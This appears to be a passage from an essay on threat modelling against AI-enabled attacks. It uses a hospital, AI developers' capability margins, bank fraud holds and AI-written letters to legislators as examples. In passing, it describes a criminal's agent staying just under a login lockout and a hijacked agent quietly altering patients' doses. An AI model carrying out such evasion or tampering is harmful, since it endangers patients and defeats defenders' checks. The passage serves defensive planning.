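Publication would help defenders more if researchers told them how to respond. Only 31% of the audited papers did, and most of that advice was general. 7% gave advice specific to AI attackers, such as traps that waste an agent's time.

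A sensible test for a publication is how much it adds to the tools criminals already have. Goldstein and Sastry recommend the same comparison for AI systems. A criminal would learn very little from a warning that intruders may spread from a contractor's laptop, but the warning could be useful to thousands of hospitals. Working code for an unpatched flaw in a medical scanner would help him much more. Researchers should normally publish the warning and hold back the code until hospitals have had time to fix the flaw.

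The hospital should also keep some details of its threat model private. If a criminal learns that the hospital blocks logins after 50 failures an hour, his agent can stop at 49.

Conferences have started to pressure researchers. Happe and Cito found that all six security conferences they examined reserve the right in 2026 to reject papers that don't meet their ethics rules. USENIX Security requires authors to describe their mitigations or list the risks they haven't addressed. Such rules can improve future papers but can't withdraw code that people have already downloaded.

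### Preparing for attacks that nobody predicted

Requirements based on outcomes are the best protection against an attack that nobody listed. The hospital's requirement to restore medication records within four hours applies whether a criminal, a hijacked agent or a failed update made them unavailable. However, the hospital still has to identify the loss it wants to prevent or repair. If an agent quietly changed patients' doses, the records would stay available, and the hospital might copy the wrong doses into its backup. The hospital would need another requirement for this, for example that a pharmacist learns within an hour of any change that no doctor approved.

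Being able to recover also helps when an attacker adapts, because a tested backup works however they got in. Inexperienced people tend to neglect this kind of defence. In an experiment by Meland, Bernsmed and colleagues, students found most of the threats that experts had found, and some others, but they concentrated on prevention, while experienced professionals gave more weight to managing an incident after it began. Recovery is much less useful when the harm is permanent, since restoring the hospital's stolen records from a backup wouldn't make them private again.

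Developers can account for unknown capabilities by leaving a safety margin. Goldstein and Sastry suggest that they allow for improvements that come after training, such as better tools. In an invented example, a developer requires stronger safeguards once a model can complete attacks that would take an expert 40 hours, and the model manages 15-hour attacks in tests. If better tools and further training have tripled what earlier models could do, the developer should treat this one as capable of 45-hour attacks and add the safeguards now. A real developer would have to justify its multiplier. Too large a margin would block legitimate users for no benefit, but even a threefold margin would be too small if somebody found a way to improve the model fivefold.

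Triggers for revising the threat model help defenders respond to capabilities they didn't know about and warnings they might otherwise ignore. For example, the hospital could commit to retesting its divided network within 14 days of an agent solving a test range with active human defenders. To make sure someone acts on the result, the hospital should name the person responsible and set a consequence for missing the deadline, such as suspending contractors' remote access until she completes the test. Someone should stage a warning once a year to check that the hospital follows this procedure.

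Nobody can write a specific trigger for an attack they haven't imagined, but the hospital can add a general one that starts a review after any incident that doesn't fit the threat model. This won't protect the first victim, but it could protect later ones if victims share what they learn.

The hospital should usually put recovery first, because it helps with all four causes of failure when the damage is reversible. AI developers have more reason to invest in margin and triggers, because they can see a new model's abilities before outsiders can.

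### Fraud and persuasion

Most of this evidence comes from computer security, and attack chains for fraud and persuasion are less well mapped. A fraudster has to find a victim, win her trust, get her to pay and move the money before the bank can stop him. An agent could talk to thousands of potential victims at once. But if the fraudster has only ten bank accounts to receive the money, the accounts may be the bottleneck, and a defender who studies only the quality of the messages would miss that constraint.

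Outcome-based requirements can work well here. A bank could hold every first payment above $2,000 to a new recipient for 24 hours, whether a person or an agent persuaded the customer to send it. Testers could check the hold with staged payments. The delay gives the customer time to think or talk to her family, although a victim who still trusts the fraudster will let the payment go through.

It is harder to say where an attack by persuasion ends or whether it succeeded. In an experiment that Goldstein and Sastry describe, researchers sent letters written by people and by AI to 7,132 US state legislators. They replied to the AI letters only a few percent less often. This is good evidence that someone could use AI to pose as many constituents, but a reply doesn't show that a legislator changed their vote.

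Legislators' offices could ask senders to confirm that they live in the district, which would be more useful than trying to detect AI writing. This check would catch invented constituents, but it wouldn't help if an agent had persuaded real ones to write, because their letters would be genuine. Their earlier opinions also couldn't be restored, as lost data can be from a backup.

An AI developer might notice the campaign sooner, but a single persuasive letter is usually harmless, and the developer often can't see who receives it. Another study cited by Goldstein and Sastry modelled how much money propagandists could save with a language model. The savings depended partly on how many of the model's texts were usable and how likely the operation was to be discovered. Social media companies and developers could therefore make such campaigns less worthwhile by comparing signs of coordinated accounts,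 even if they can't judge the intent behind each message.
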